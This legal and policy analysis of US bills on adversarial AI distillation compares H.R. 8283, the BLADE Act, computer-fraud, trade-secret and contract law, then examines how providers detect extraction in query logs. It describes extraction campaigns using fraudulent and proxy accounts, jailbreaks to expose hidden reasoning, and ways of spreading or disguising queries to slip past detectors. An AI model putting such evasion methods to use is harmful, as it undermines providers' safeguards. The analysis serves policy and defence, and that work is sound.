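**Safety researchers and evaluators.** People who only measure a model are at greater risk from its provider's terms than from the bill. xAI's May terms prohibited benchmarking, and OpenAI and Google prohibit bypassing safety measures, which testers do to find out whether the measures work. A provider could close a tester's account for breaking these terms. But a tester who trains nothing and has no plan to improve another model has not carried out an attack, and neither had the benchmarking team in Beijing. Maldonado warned in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that new measures might "inadvertently criminalize standard academic benchmarking", but H.R. 8283 as drafted would not do that.

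The risk is greater when researchers use a model's answers for training. Suppose a team in Edinburgh trains a detector on a model's harmful answers so that other developers can filter such answers out. OpenAI's exception covers the detector only while the team keeps it to itself. Once the team shares it, whether the terms allow it depends on whether OpenAI sells something similar. The team would need SpaceXSI's permission to train the detector at all. An American team in the same position could not be an entity of concern, but its British co-authors could.

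**Makers of open datasets.** All four contracts let customers keep whatever rights there are in the outputs, or at least do not claim those rights for the provider, but this does not entitle customers to publish outputs for every use. Anthropic prohibits customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, and SpaceXSI prohibits them from permitting any third party to train on outputs. Posting a large file of answers under a license that allows every use could break either rule. For some models still in preview, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* prohibit disclosing outputs to third parties at all. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent restriction, so publishing a dataset of its models' outputs is less likely to be a breach.

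Even if publication breaks the contract, the purpose of collecting the data still matters, as it did for the researcher in Toronto. Officials could easily infer that purpose when a publisher describes the file as training data.

Datasets also make it harder to tell whether a later model derives from a closed one. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a developer who uses a GPT model's outputs to train a small program that turns PDF files into clean text. The developer converts many documents with it and trains a new language model on the text. Lambert asks whether the new model was distilled from GPT.

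The small program is enough to bring the developer's queries under the bill, because it is "another AI model" and the developer queried GPT to train it. OpenAI's terms have an exception for classifiers, but it may not apply, because the program probably does more than "organize" data. The developer would then have to argue that the program does not compete with OpenAI's models. The final language model is more likely to compete with them, but it learned mostly from the documents and may have gained very little of GPT's skill.

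**Developers who use generated code or data.** A programmer in Bangalore who has a model write the training code for a rival chatbot breaks OpenAI's clause on its plain wording, because the code is an output and the programmer is using it to develop a competing model. SpaceXSI's clause is less clear, because using code to run a training program may not be using an output "to train" in the intended sense. Whichever clause applies, it is doubtful, as it was for the engineer with a bug, that the programmer has extracted the model's capabilities. Someone who only publishes software containing generated code faces little risk if a stranger later trains a model on it.

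Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes to serve as training examples, is closer to what the bill describes, and its use is common. Interconnects judges that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. In the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly." A test based only on breach of contract would give officials far more foreign suspects than they could investigate.

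**Customers of resellers.** Many people use a model without seeing its owner's contract. Some buy access from an authorized cloud company. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* applies Anthropic's ban on building competing models to customers of Amazon's cloud, so those customers have at least accepted the rule. Others use an app built on the API. SpaceXSI requires its customers to impose terms on their users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do, but an app's maker may forget to include them.

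Suppose a Vietnamese developer uses such an app to generate training data, and the app's terms do not mention training. The developer has broken no promise, but the bill's test is whether the *querying* violated terms "established by the owner or authorized provider", not whether the developer accepted them. An official could therefore find a violation. The developer's best reply is that someone who never agreed to a contract cannot violate it.

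A customer of an unauthorized reseller has a weaker defense. OpenAI prohibits buying and selling API keys, and Anthropic prohibits resale without approval. A key bought from such a reseller is probably an "unauthorized credential", so a foreign developer who used one to collect training data would meet the definition even if the reseller's website looked genuine.

### The dispute over using terms as the legal test

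On 29 July, 何 reported an objection to private terms and a proposal to require account fraud and systematic extraction instead. Both closely match those of Maldonado (2026) in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published in English that month. Maldonado wants Congress to narrow the definition and then pass the bill, and adds that terms of service often prohibit conduct that poses little or no security risk. Maldonado's proposed safe harbors (explicit protections) would also cover academic research.

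The example of the Chilean hospital group supports most of this. Its choice of supplier would determine whether it counted as an attacker or an ordinary customer. Under Maldonado's test, it would be an ordinary customer in all four cases because it committed no fraud.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) questions calling distillation theft, because if every breach of terms counts as theft, "the concept has no limiting principle". Sokhansanj would concentrate on false identities and other ways around access controls, where computer-fraud law is also more likely to apply, and warns against restrictions that serve AI companies' commercial interests more than the public's.

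That warning is too strong for most of the bill but right about the bans on competing models. Those bans protect a provider's market, and a model can be dangerous without competing with anything. For example, a drone maker in a country where Google offers Gemini could use Gemini's answers to train a targeting model. This may break Google's rules on harmful uses but probably not its ban on competing models, so the bill's test about terms would not apply, whereas a foreign company that trained a harmless rival chatbot would meet the test.

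Enforcement is another weakness. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite many examples of users repeatedly violating such terms and doubt that the terms are enforceable. Interconnects describes the bans on competing models as largely unenforced. Long tolerance would not necessarily protect a customer, because OpenAI and Anthropic both state that overlooking one breach does not waive their rights over later ones. A provider could ignore a practice for years and then report a single foreign rival for it. The bill does not require the term to be enforceable in court.

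Supporters can reply that the bill does not punish every breach. The word "specifically" limits the contract-terms test to bans on building or improving another model, so it does not cover rules on late payment, benchmarking or clinical use. The test probably also excludes OpenAI's general ban on "model extraction or stealing attacks", which appears in a definition of reverse engineering alongside attempts to discover source code. This answers much of Maldonado's complaint about harmless breaches, but it does not help the hospital group, because SpaceXSI's terms specifically ban training.

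The bill's exclusion and opening statement also protect authorized training. FDD Action (2026) relied on the distinction between authorized and unauthorized training when it endorsed the bill on 30 June, arguing that the bill targets theft "without burdening innovation". That is true for customers with permission, but permission depends on the provider's contract, so the exclusion cannot correct a contract whose restrictions are too broad.

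The best argument for using contract terms to separate copying from legitimate use is that somebody has to decide what is authorized, and the owner is the obvious choice. The U.S. House text defines an owner partly by its right to authorize or restrict access, use and extraction. A company that may refuse to sell access may presumably also sell it on conditions. IAPS also draws the line at the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. In Senate testimony on 22 April, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged the Chinese campaigns they detected to be contractual violations, because the aim was to train directly competing models.

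Providers have a right to set conditions, but that right does not determine what the penalty for breaking them should be. A provider can close an account or sue for breach of contract without any action by Congress. The case for federal sanctions depends on harm to national security, which none of the four clauses measures.

Those Chinese campaigns also do not show that the test about terms is necessary. Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so the bill's test about credentials would cover them. More generally, a lab in China can hardly query OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models directly without getting around a location restriction. Removing the test about terms would therefore do little to weaken the bill against the labs that most concern the sponsors. It would matter more for models sold without such a restriction, as SpaceXSI's appear to be, and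 for companies in third countries that use honest accounts.

The government is also a customer. Maldonado notes that the Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 percent of relevant military queries. This creates pressure to train models not to refuse. Maldonado considers such work on lawfully acquired models entirely different from fraudulent extraction, but wants Congress to say so explicitly. The bill could not apply to a federal agency, because the agency is not foreign. OpenAI's contract still could, because the federal version keeps the ban on competing models, though it removes OpenAI's general right to suspend a customer for breaking the agreement.

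Congress could set one rule for every provider, such as a ban on systematic extraction to train a general-purpose model. An owner's permission would remain a defense, but its contract terms could not extend the rule. The Chilean hospital group would then be safe with all four providers. Officials would still have to decide what counts as systematic, and a lab could respond by spreading its queries across many small customers.

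## How other laws and proposals draw the line

An AI company that catches a rival training on its model's answers can already sue. Federal law prohibits some unauthorized access to computers and the theft of trade secrets, copyright protects original works, and contract law covers broken terms of service. Maldonado thinks the computer-fraud and trade secret statutes are "likely not enough" against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction. These laws also cover different people from the bill. Two earlier cases help compare them: the Hangzhou lab that opened 500 accounts in invented names, and the Lisbon start-up that opened its account honestly but broke a ban on training.

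### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking statute. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. For years, courts disagreed about whether people exceed their authorized access when they use a computer for a purpose its owner prohibits.

The Supreme Court settled most of that dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, which his department's rules prohibited. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to access the database and his reason for doing so didn't matter. Under the ruling, people exceed authorized access only when they enter files or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

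The Lisbon start-up's position is much like the sergeant's. It has permission to query the model but does so for a prohibited purpose, so it has very probably not violated the CFAA, although its querying is an attack under the bill.

hiQ Labs, a data company, used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. In 2022 a federal appeals court held, at a preliminary stage, that collecting pages anyone could read without logging in was probably not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). That reasoning is of little help to a company that copies a model through an API, because the API refuses any request without a key. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so copying public pages can breach a contract even if it does not violate the CFAA.

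The Hangzhou lab is at much greater risk because of its false accounts. *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest AI companies, finds that courts have accepted CFAA claims against people who lost their access and came back through fake accounts. The claim is less certain if the provider has never closed any of the lab's accounts, because the provider itself issued the keys, even though the named account holders don't exist. *Van Buren* also left open whether a limit on access must be technical or can come from a contract alone. A block on Chinese internet addresses is therefore better evidence of unauthorized access than a clause that excludes Chinese customers.

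A provider that sues must also prove a loss of at least $5,000. According to Variant, some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defenses, while others require harm to the computers themselves. In the latter courts, a provider could prove unauthorized access and still lose, because someone who copies a model by paying for every query does not harm the servers.

The CFAA covers more than the bill in one respect, because a basic violation does not depend on why someone wanted access. The Shanghai programmer who used a VPN to write code for a shoe shop and the Beijing team that only benchmarked the model both got around a geographic block. Neither carried out a model extraction attack, but a provider could accuse both of unauthorized access. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop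 a private company from suing.

### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue anyone who wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses its trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because others do not know it and that the company has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The Act treats misrepresentation as a wrongful way to acquire a secret, but it allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works.

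A closed model's weights easily qualify as a trade secret. Its answers are harder to protect, because the provider sells them to anyone who accepts its terms. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler, describes a theory that would help the provider by treating everything the model learned in training as a secret that the owner has made available only through controlled access. A defendant would reply that buying a service, studying it and building a competitor is ordinary reverse engineering. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the terms of service turns that into misappropriation.

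The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was public. Tishler can easily imagine a court applying this reasoning to distillation.

Two differences weaken the comparison with Compulife. Compulife's secret was the database that its quotes came from, so collecting enough quotes reproduced part of it. A model generates answers instead of storing them, and a student model trained on those answers ends up with different weights. The court also reasoned that Compulife had invited only as many requests as a person could make by hand, whereas an API provider invites requests from programs and charges for them. The precedent fits a bot that collects answers from a chat website better than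 a program that queries an API.

According to Variant, no court has accepted that answers collected at scale count as the secrets behind them. In June 2026, the New York Times reported that courts had not explicitly decided whether distillation violates the Act, as quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

A provider would have a better claim if the copier had used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions, to obtain reasoning that the provider hides from all its customers. The copier could not describe that text as part of the product, because the provider never sold it. If the Hangzhou lab had obtained such text through its misrepresentations, it would have obtained something arguably secret. Without such text, the lab's false accounts prove improper means but not that a secret existed, and the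 Lisbon start-up can also rely on reverse engineering.

Trade secret law can also cover someone who never queried the model. A person who uses a secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had obtained it improperly. The Shenzhen lab that trained on a published file of answers probably did not carry out an attack under the bill, but it could face a trade secret claim if it knew the file came from fraudulent accounts. However, any secret in the file may have lost its protection when the file was published. Tishler raises the same problem for a start-up that builds on an open model without knowing its developer had distilled it from a closed one.

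A recent case shows how much evidence a plaintiff needs before it sues. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, which concerned an engineer's recruiting presentation, not distillation. According to Beck Reed Riden, the judge held that passively receiving a secret is not misappropriation, and that xAI had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI knew what it was receiving. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees. Sending a model millions of queries is hardly passive, but a defendant could say that it used the answers to check its own model and never trained on them. Elon Musk called such checking "standard practice" when he testified about xAI. The provider might be unable to disprove the defendant's claim without the defendant's internal records.

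### Declaring extraction to be trade secret theft

IAPS proposes amending H.R. 8283 to treat every entity identified in the bill's assessment as having taken part in conduct linked to "the significant theft of trade secrets". The government would then not have to say which secret an attacker took or show that its owner had protected it.

The aim is to help make sanctions available under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law directs the president to sanction foreign persons who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. It also covers chief executives and directors of the companies involved, and its penalties include limits on loans from American banks. H.R. 8283 on its own provides only for the Entity List and a freeze on property, and it has no separate provision for people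 who merely benefit from an attack.

Under the amendment, officials would still have to establish under the 2022 law that a person acted knowingly and that the theft was a threat. The amendment would not change the rules for private trade secret suits, though plaintiffs would surely cite it.

It would also cover more than extraction. The assessment identifies providers of fraudulent account networks too, so the government would treat someone who sold accounts as connected to trade secret theft, even if the buyers only used the accounts to write emails. And because it would be as broad as the bill's definition, the Chilean hospital group that trained a classifier on SpaceXSI's outputs could get the same label as the Hangzhou lab.

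### Copyright and contract

Copyright law is the least suited to API copying. A copier takes only the model's answers, and the US Copyright Office does not treat purely AI-generated text as having a human author, which copyright requires. The large providers' contracts also leave any rights in the answers with the customer. The weights may also lack a human author, and the copier never gets access to them. Federal law also prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, but that doesn't help a provider whose answers have no copyright.

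Even if a court found a protected work, the copier could argue fair use, which permits some copying for new purposes. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the court rejected that defense for a start-up that had used headnotes from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing research tool. The ruling is a useful precedent for an AI company, but it concerned headnotes written by people, not text generated by a model. AI companies also rely on fair use themselves. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the court accepted that training on authors' books was fair use, and Anthropic later settled the remaining piracy claims for $1.5 billion. If Anthropic sued a distiller for copyright infringement, it would be arguing against the defense it used in that case.

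Contract law fits much better in theory, because the provider does not have to identify a secret, show that anyone broke into a computer, or prove that the customer meant to break the terms. Both the Hangzhou lab and the Lisbon start-up are in breach of contract.

Federal copyright law can override a contract claim that is really about copying. When the social network X sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim because the only harm X alleged came from copying and selling the data. A distiller could make the same argument against a ban on training. Bans on false names and shared keys are safer from this argument because they restrict how customers behave rather than what they copy.

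When Reddit sued Anthropic for copying posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. In March 2026 that court disagreed and sent the case back to state court. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, but a provider suing over distillation would want to cite it. If that provider were Anthropic, it would have to contradict its earlier position.

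A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. A lab that buys answers from a reseller may have no contract with the model's owner. The owner would then have to show that the lab and the reseller acted together. The owner of an American model may also win a judgment that it cannot collect in China, which Variant calls "a right without a remedy". Tishler told the New York Times that American courts would struggle to address conduct outside the United States.

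H.R. 8283 would avoid these difficulties. Its terms test relies on the ban in the provider's contract, but officials would not have to prove that the copier agreed to it, that the provider lost money, or that copyright law does not preempt the claim. They could also enforce a trade restriction without a Chinese court. This is a strong reason to create government penalties for labs that private lawsuits cannot affect, but a weaker reason to apply them to the Lisbon start-up, which the provider could sue in Portugal.

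### The White House memorandum

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the April memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It gives instructions within the government, so it creates no new offense or penalty. Its description of the problem is much narrower than the bill's. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memorandum's account of coordinated campaigns that use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The memorandum accuses no company by name, according to Defense One (2026).

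Just Security quotes its promises to tell American AI companies about "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation", to develop defenses with them and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The Lisbon start-up and the Chilean hospital group fall well short of industrial scale, as does an academic who asks a model a few thousand questions.

Without a number, "industrial-scale" is hard to apply to cases in the middle. The Hangzhou lab sent three million queries, which sounds industrial, but it used 500 accounts rather than tens of thousands. Because the memorandum emphasizes evasion, it is also unclear whether the term covers a large lab that collects millions of answers through accounts in its own name and trains on them. Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, stressed secrecy again when he accused Moonshot in July. As Johnson reported, he contrasted "large-scale,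 covert industrial distillation" with legitimate distillation that makes smaller and more efficient models.

The memorandum does not need to settle such cases, because its commitments are to share information and plan a response. To use its wording to decide whom to punish, officials would need a more exact threshold and evidence that a company had crossed it. China's Foreign Ministry has already called the American claims groundless (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

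### The BLADE Act

Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or BLADE Act, on 5 August 2026 as a Senate counterpart to H.R. 8283. Its cosponsors are two Democrats and one Republican, Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, where the bill was referred. Most of its definition of a model extraction attack matches the House bill word for word, but several small differences affect who it covers.

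The most important change replaces "such querying" with "such extraction". This fixes the House bill's grammar and means an attack no longer has to involve queries. A hacker who gets past a server's security and copies a model's weights to improve another model would probably fall under the Senate text. The change also gives officials a slightly better argument against the Shenzhen lab, because they would not have to attribute someone else's queries to it. They would still have to explain how training on a public file extracts anything from the original model.

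The Senate's BLADE Act counts only terms set by the model's owner, while the House bill also counts those set by an authorized provider. A cloud company's own ban on training would therefore not be enough under the BLADE Act. Unlike the House bill, the BLADE Act also defines "United States person", which covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Austin is a US person, so the government could not name it as an attacker. An American engineer working in Shanghai could not be a "person of concern" either, though her Chinese employer could.

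The two bills differ more in their penalties than in their definitions. Under the House bill, a committee of officials votes on whether to add an attacker to the Entity List, and the president "may" freeze its property. Under the BLADE Act, Commerce "shall" add every attacker and account provider it identifies, along with their majority-owned subsidiaries, and the president "shall" block their property. The president can waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The announcement from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), says the Act would "authorize" these measures, which understates the bill's mandatory wording.

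Mandatory penalties make the definition's breadth much more serious. The BLADE Act has "Large-scale" in its title, but it sets no minimum scale, adds no research exemption, and does not require the attacker to know the terms. If Commerce identified the Chilean hospital group as an attacker, it would have to add the group to the Entity List, and the president would have to block the group's property or send Congress a waiver. Under the House bill, officials could identify the group and then decide against both penalties. The BLADE Act's exception for sales of medicine and medical devices would ease the block on property but not the listing.

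Before Hagerty introduced this bill, Just Security argued in an analysis of the House bill that discretion gives the president leverage. A government can delay sanctions, or offer to withhold them if a company stops. A mandatory trigger removes those options. The waiver in the BLADE Act restores some of them, but using it requires a formal explanation to Congress, which is a political burden. The sponsors may intend that burden if they doubt that a president would otherwise act against large Chinese companies. The burden would be easier to justify if the definition covered only the kind of campaign that the sponsors describe.

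### A definition from the standards agency

The AI Cyber Defense Act, an October 2026 House bill from Representatives Pat Harrigan (R) and George Whitesides (D), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop voluntary standards for preventing foreign distillation attacks. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among developers of open models.

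The bill covers organizations headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and others that act under the direction of companies based there. NIST's director could designate more. The Lisbon start-up would normally fall outside this group, but H.R. 8283 covers it because of what it did. The new bill names Iran and North Korea from the start, while H.R. 8283 leaves it to the government to add them.

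Leaving the definition to engineers would let them consult providers and researchers, test a proposed threshold against real query logs, and revise it as copying methods change. Maldonado also wants NIST to develop standards for detecting extraction and tracing it to its source. A mistake in a voluntary standard would do less damage than one in a sanctions law, although a provider that followed a bad standard could still block legitimate customers.

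NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which would run the assessment under the amended H.R. 8283. If Congress passed both bills, one department could have two definitions of roughly the same conduct. A query pattern that NIST considered normal research might still meet the statutory definition of an attack. Congress could prevent this by telling Commerce to use NIST's threshold when deciding which cases to pursue.

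Other proposals mention extraction but don't offer a test of this kind. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) lists "model extraction" among seven security threats that a federal AI standards body would address. According to Senator Adam Schiff's office, a July bill would let AI companies share more information about distillation attacks and other threats (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

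### The tests side by side

| Instrument | Conduct | Threshold | State of mind | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Unauthorized extraction from a closed model | Evaded controls, false credentials or a broken ban on training | Purpose of building or improving a model | Training the owner permits |
| BLADE Act | The same, probably including theft of weights | The same, but only the owner's terms count | The same | The same |
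| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorized access to a computer | A barrier to access; $5,000 loss in a civil suit | Intentional access | Misuse of permitted access |
| Trade secret law | Acquiring, disclosing or using a secret | A protected secret and improper means | Knew or had reason to know | Reverse engineering; independent discovery |
| Copyright | Copying a protected work | Human authorship | None | Fair use |
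| Contract | Breaking agreed terms | A binding agreement; loss, to recover damages | None, unless the clause depends on purpose | Whatever the contract allows |
| NSTM-4 | Foreign distillation campaigns | Industrial scale, with no number | Deliberate | Legitimate distillation |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Foreign distillation attacks | NIST would decide | NIST would decide | Normal sharing among open-model developers |
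| IAPS amendment | Extraction or account supply identified under H.R. 8283 | H.R. 8283's, plus a significant threat under the 2022 law | Knowledge, under the 2022 law | H.R. 8283's |

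## Finding extraction in query logs

A provider can often tell that an account gave a false name or connected from a blocked country. It cannot see what the customer did with the answers, so the purpose of the queries is the hardest part of H.R. 8283's definition to prove. Section 3(11)(B) of the U.S. House of Representatives text lets officials infer purpose from "the totality of circumstances" and lists four kinds of evidence:

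1. the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the querying;
2. a concentration of queries on specific model capabilities;
3. the coordinated use of several accounts;
4. a correlation between the querying and the development timeline of another AI model.

The word "including" comes before the list, so officials may use other evidence. The bill sets no thresholds or weights for the factors. The inference concerns only purpose, so officials must still prove the rest of the definition.

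### Measuring the bill's four factors

Volume and timing are the easiest to measure. The provider counts an account's requests per hour, notes when the account is active, and compares both with similar customers. It can measure structure by ignoring the parts of each prompt that vary and counting how often the rest recurs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate example of a recurring prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but it became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

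A firm that processes documents in bulk can produce a similar log. An insurer with two million claims to summarize will write one template, insert a different claim each time and run the job overnight. Its prompts contain material from its own business, whereas a distiller's prompts are more often self-contained exercises. That difference can help a human reviewer, but it doesn't rule out extraction, because an insurer can also train a model on the summaries.

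For the second factor, software converts each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Prompts on similar subjects get similar embeddings, so a detector can calculate what share of an account's prompts concern one narrow subject, such as competition mathematics, and how unusual that share is.

Benchmark runs are the main activity confused with extraction. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated ordinary users who sent a standard set of school mathematics problems from three or ten accounts. These users set off one detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as simulated distillation did. The Beijing university team that only wanted to compare models' scores would probably have set it off too. A provider could check whether the questions come from a published test, but distillers also use published questions.

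A campaign can also target one capability across many subjects. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that covered a wide variety of tasks. Google inferred from that breadth that someone was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A detector that flagged only prompts on a narrow range of subjects might have missed this campaign.

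Providers look for coordinated accounts by comparing payment cards, internet addresses, prompt templates and the times of requests. Many legitimate accounts also share these things. A travel app may spread its customers' questions across 30 API keys so that no key exceeds its quota. An authorized reseller may send unrelated questions from thousands of users through a few internet addresses. Links between accounts therefore suggest a common operator or supplier, but the provider needs other evidence to determine what the accounts are used for.

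An investigator needs a suspect to apply the fourth factor, because it compares the queries with a particular model's schedule. According to Anthropic, the timing of one campaign matched the public product roadmap of the Chinese lab MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That switch is weak evidence by itself, since makers of coding tools also move to new models on release day.

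The match with the roadmap is better evidence, but a match can easily happen by chance. Suppose a lab releases a model every three months and investigators count any burst of queries in the month before a release as a match. A burst at a random time would have a one-in-three chance of matching that lab's schedule. With five such labs on unrelated schedules, the chance of matching at least one is about 87%. An honest lab may also produce a burst just before a launch, when it runs rival models on the same tests as its own to publish a comparison.

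### The companies' disclosures

In its first detailed report, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | Capabilities targeted | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; rewriting politically sensitive queries to suit censors | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
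| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Request metadata |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding; using and coordinating tools | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, product roadmap |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognize as one operation because the lab used hundreds of accounts of different types. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but its traffic showed the clearest signs of coordination.

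The bill's four factors closely follow Anthropic's post, which describes the volume, structure and focus of the prompts, coordinated accounts, and a match with a product roadmap. Huizenga introduced the bill seven weeks after the post, and the drafters may well have had it in mind. If they did, the good fit between the factors and these campaigns does not show that the factors would work as well on other campaigns.

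Outsiders also cannot check the count, because Anthropic published totals and descriptions without the underlying logs. Classifying the accounts is hard. Proxy networks resell access to people the provider does not serve, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An account in such a network may be fraudulent even though most of its queries have nothing to do with training.

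OpenAI had written to the House Select Committee on China eleven days earlier. Mahmood, in testimony prepared for an April hearing of that committee, gives the letter's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI also made the letter public, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. OpenAI said in the letter that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. The News also quotes its allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways". DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and that OpenAI said it had since detected "new, obfuscated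 methods".

OpenAI's disclosure, which Just Security treats as corroborating the pattern Anthropic described, does so only in part. Both companies named DeepSeek and described disguised access, but the quoted passages from OpenAI give no count of accounts or exchanges to compare with Anthropic's. They instead describe a lab's employees writing software to collect answers for distillation. If OpenAI can show this, officials have little need to infer purpose from the volume of queries.

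Google's report, dated the same day as OpenAI's letter, names no company behind the 100,000 prompts. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It attributes extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, and had not seen the state-backed hacking groups it tracks attack frontier models directly. These suspects are more varied than Anthropic's, and the bill could reach some of them only because it covers foreign attackers outside China and Russia.

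In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic attributed the largest to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. It counted over 23 million for Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. US security agencies made similar accusations in September, according to CyberScoop, and a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee repeated them in November.

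Some of these cases would be hard to find using the bill's factors. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The prompts came from people with ordinary tasks, so their subjects and wording would look ordinary. A query log also cannot show which answers Moonshot kept for training and which it only passed on to customers.

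According to the same report, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. The provider's records of those conversations would lead to the users or the intermediary, but not to SenseTime. This resembles the earlier case of the Shenzhen lab that trained on a published dataset, except that SenseTime paid for the data.

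### Exchanges per account

Many providers limit how much each account can send, but such a limit can miss a campaign that spreads its exchanges across many accounts. Dividing the published number of exchanges by the published number of accounts gives a low average per account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, February report | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Not stated | About 670 in total |
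| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | Up to 860 a day |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 a day |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 a day |

The figure for Zhipu is correct only if all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts, which Anthropic implies but does not state. All of these figures are averages, and some accounts must have sent far more than others. In the February report, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, or several thousand each, so the other two labs' accounts must have averaged fewer than 670 exchanges.

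A limit of 1,000 requests a day would have exceeded the average in every row that has a daily figure. A programmer whose coding tool calls the model at each step can easily send several hundred requests a day, so a limit strict enough to stop Alibaba's accounts would also stop many paying customers. To catch Moonshot's forwarded requests, the provider would need a limit of about five a day, which would make the service useless.

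The provider can detect extraction more easily by adding up the traffic of accounts that share a feature. Alibaba inserted a fixed prompt into every request, and Khilar says this prompt allowed its accounts to be linked. Their combined traffic comes to millions of exchanges a day from one apparent source, a volume that is hard to mistake for a programmer's use.

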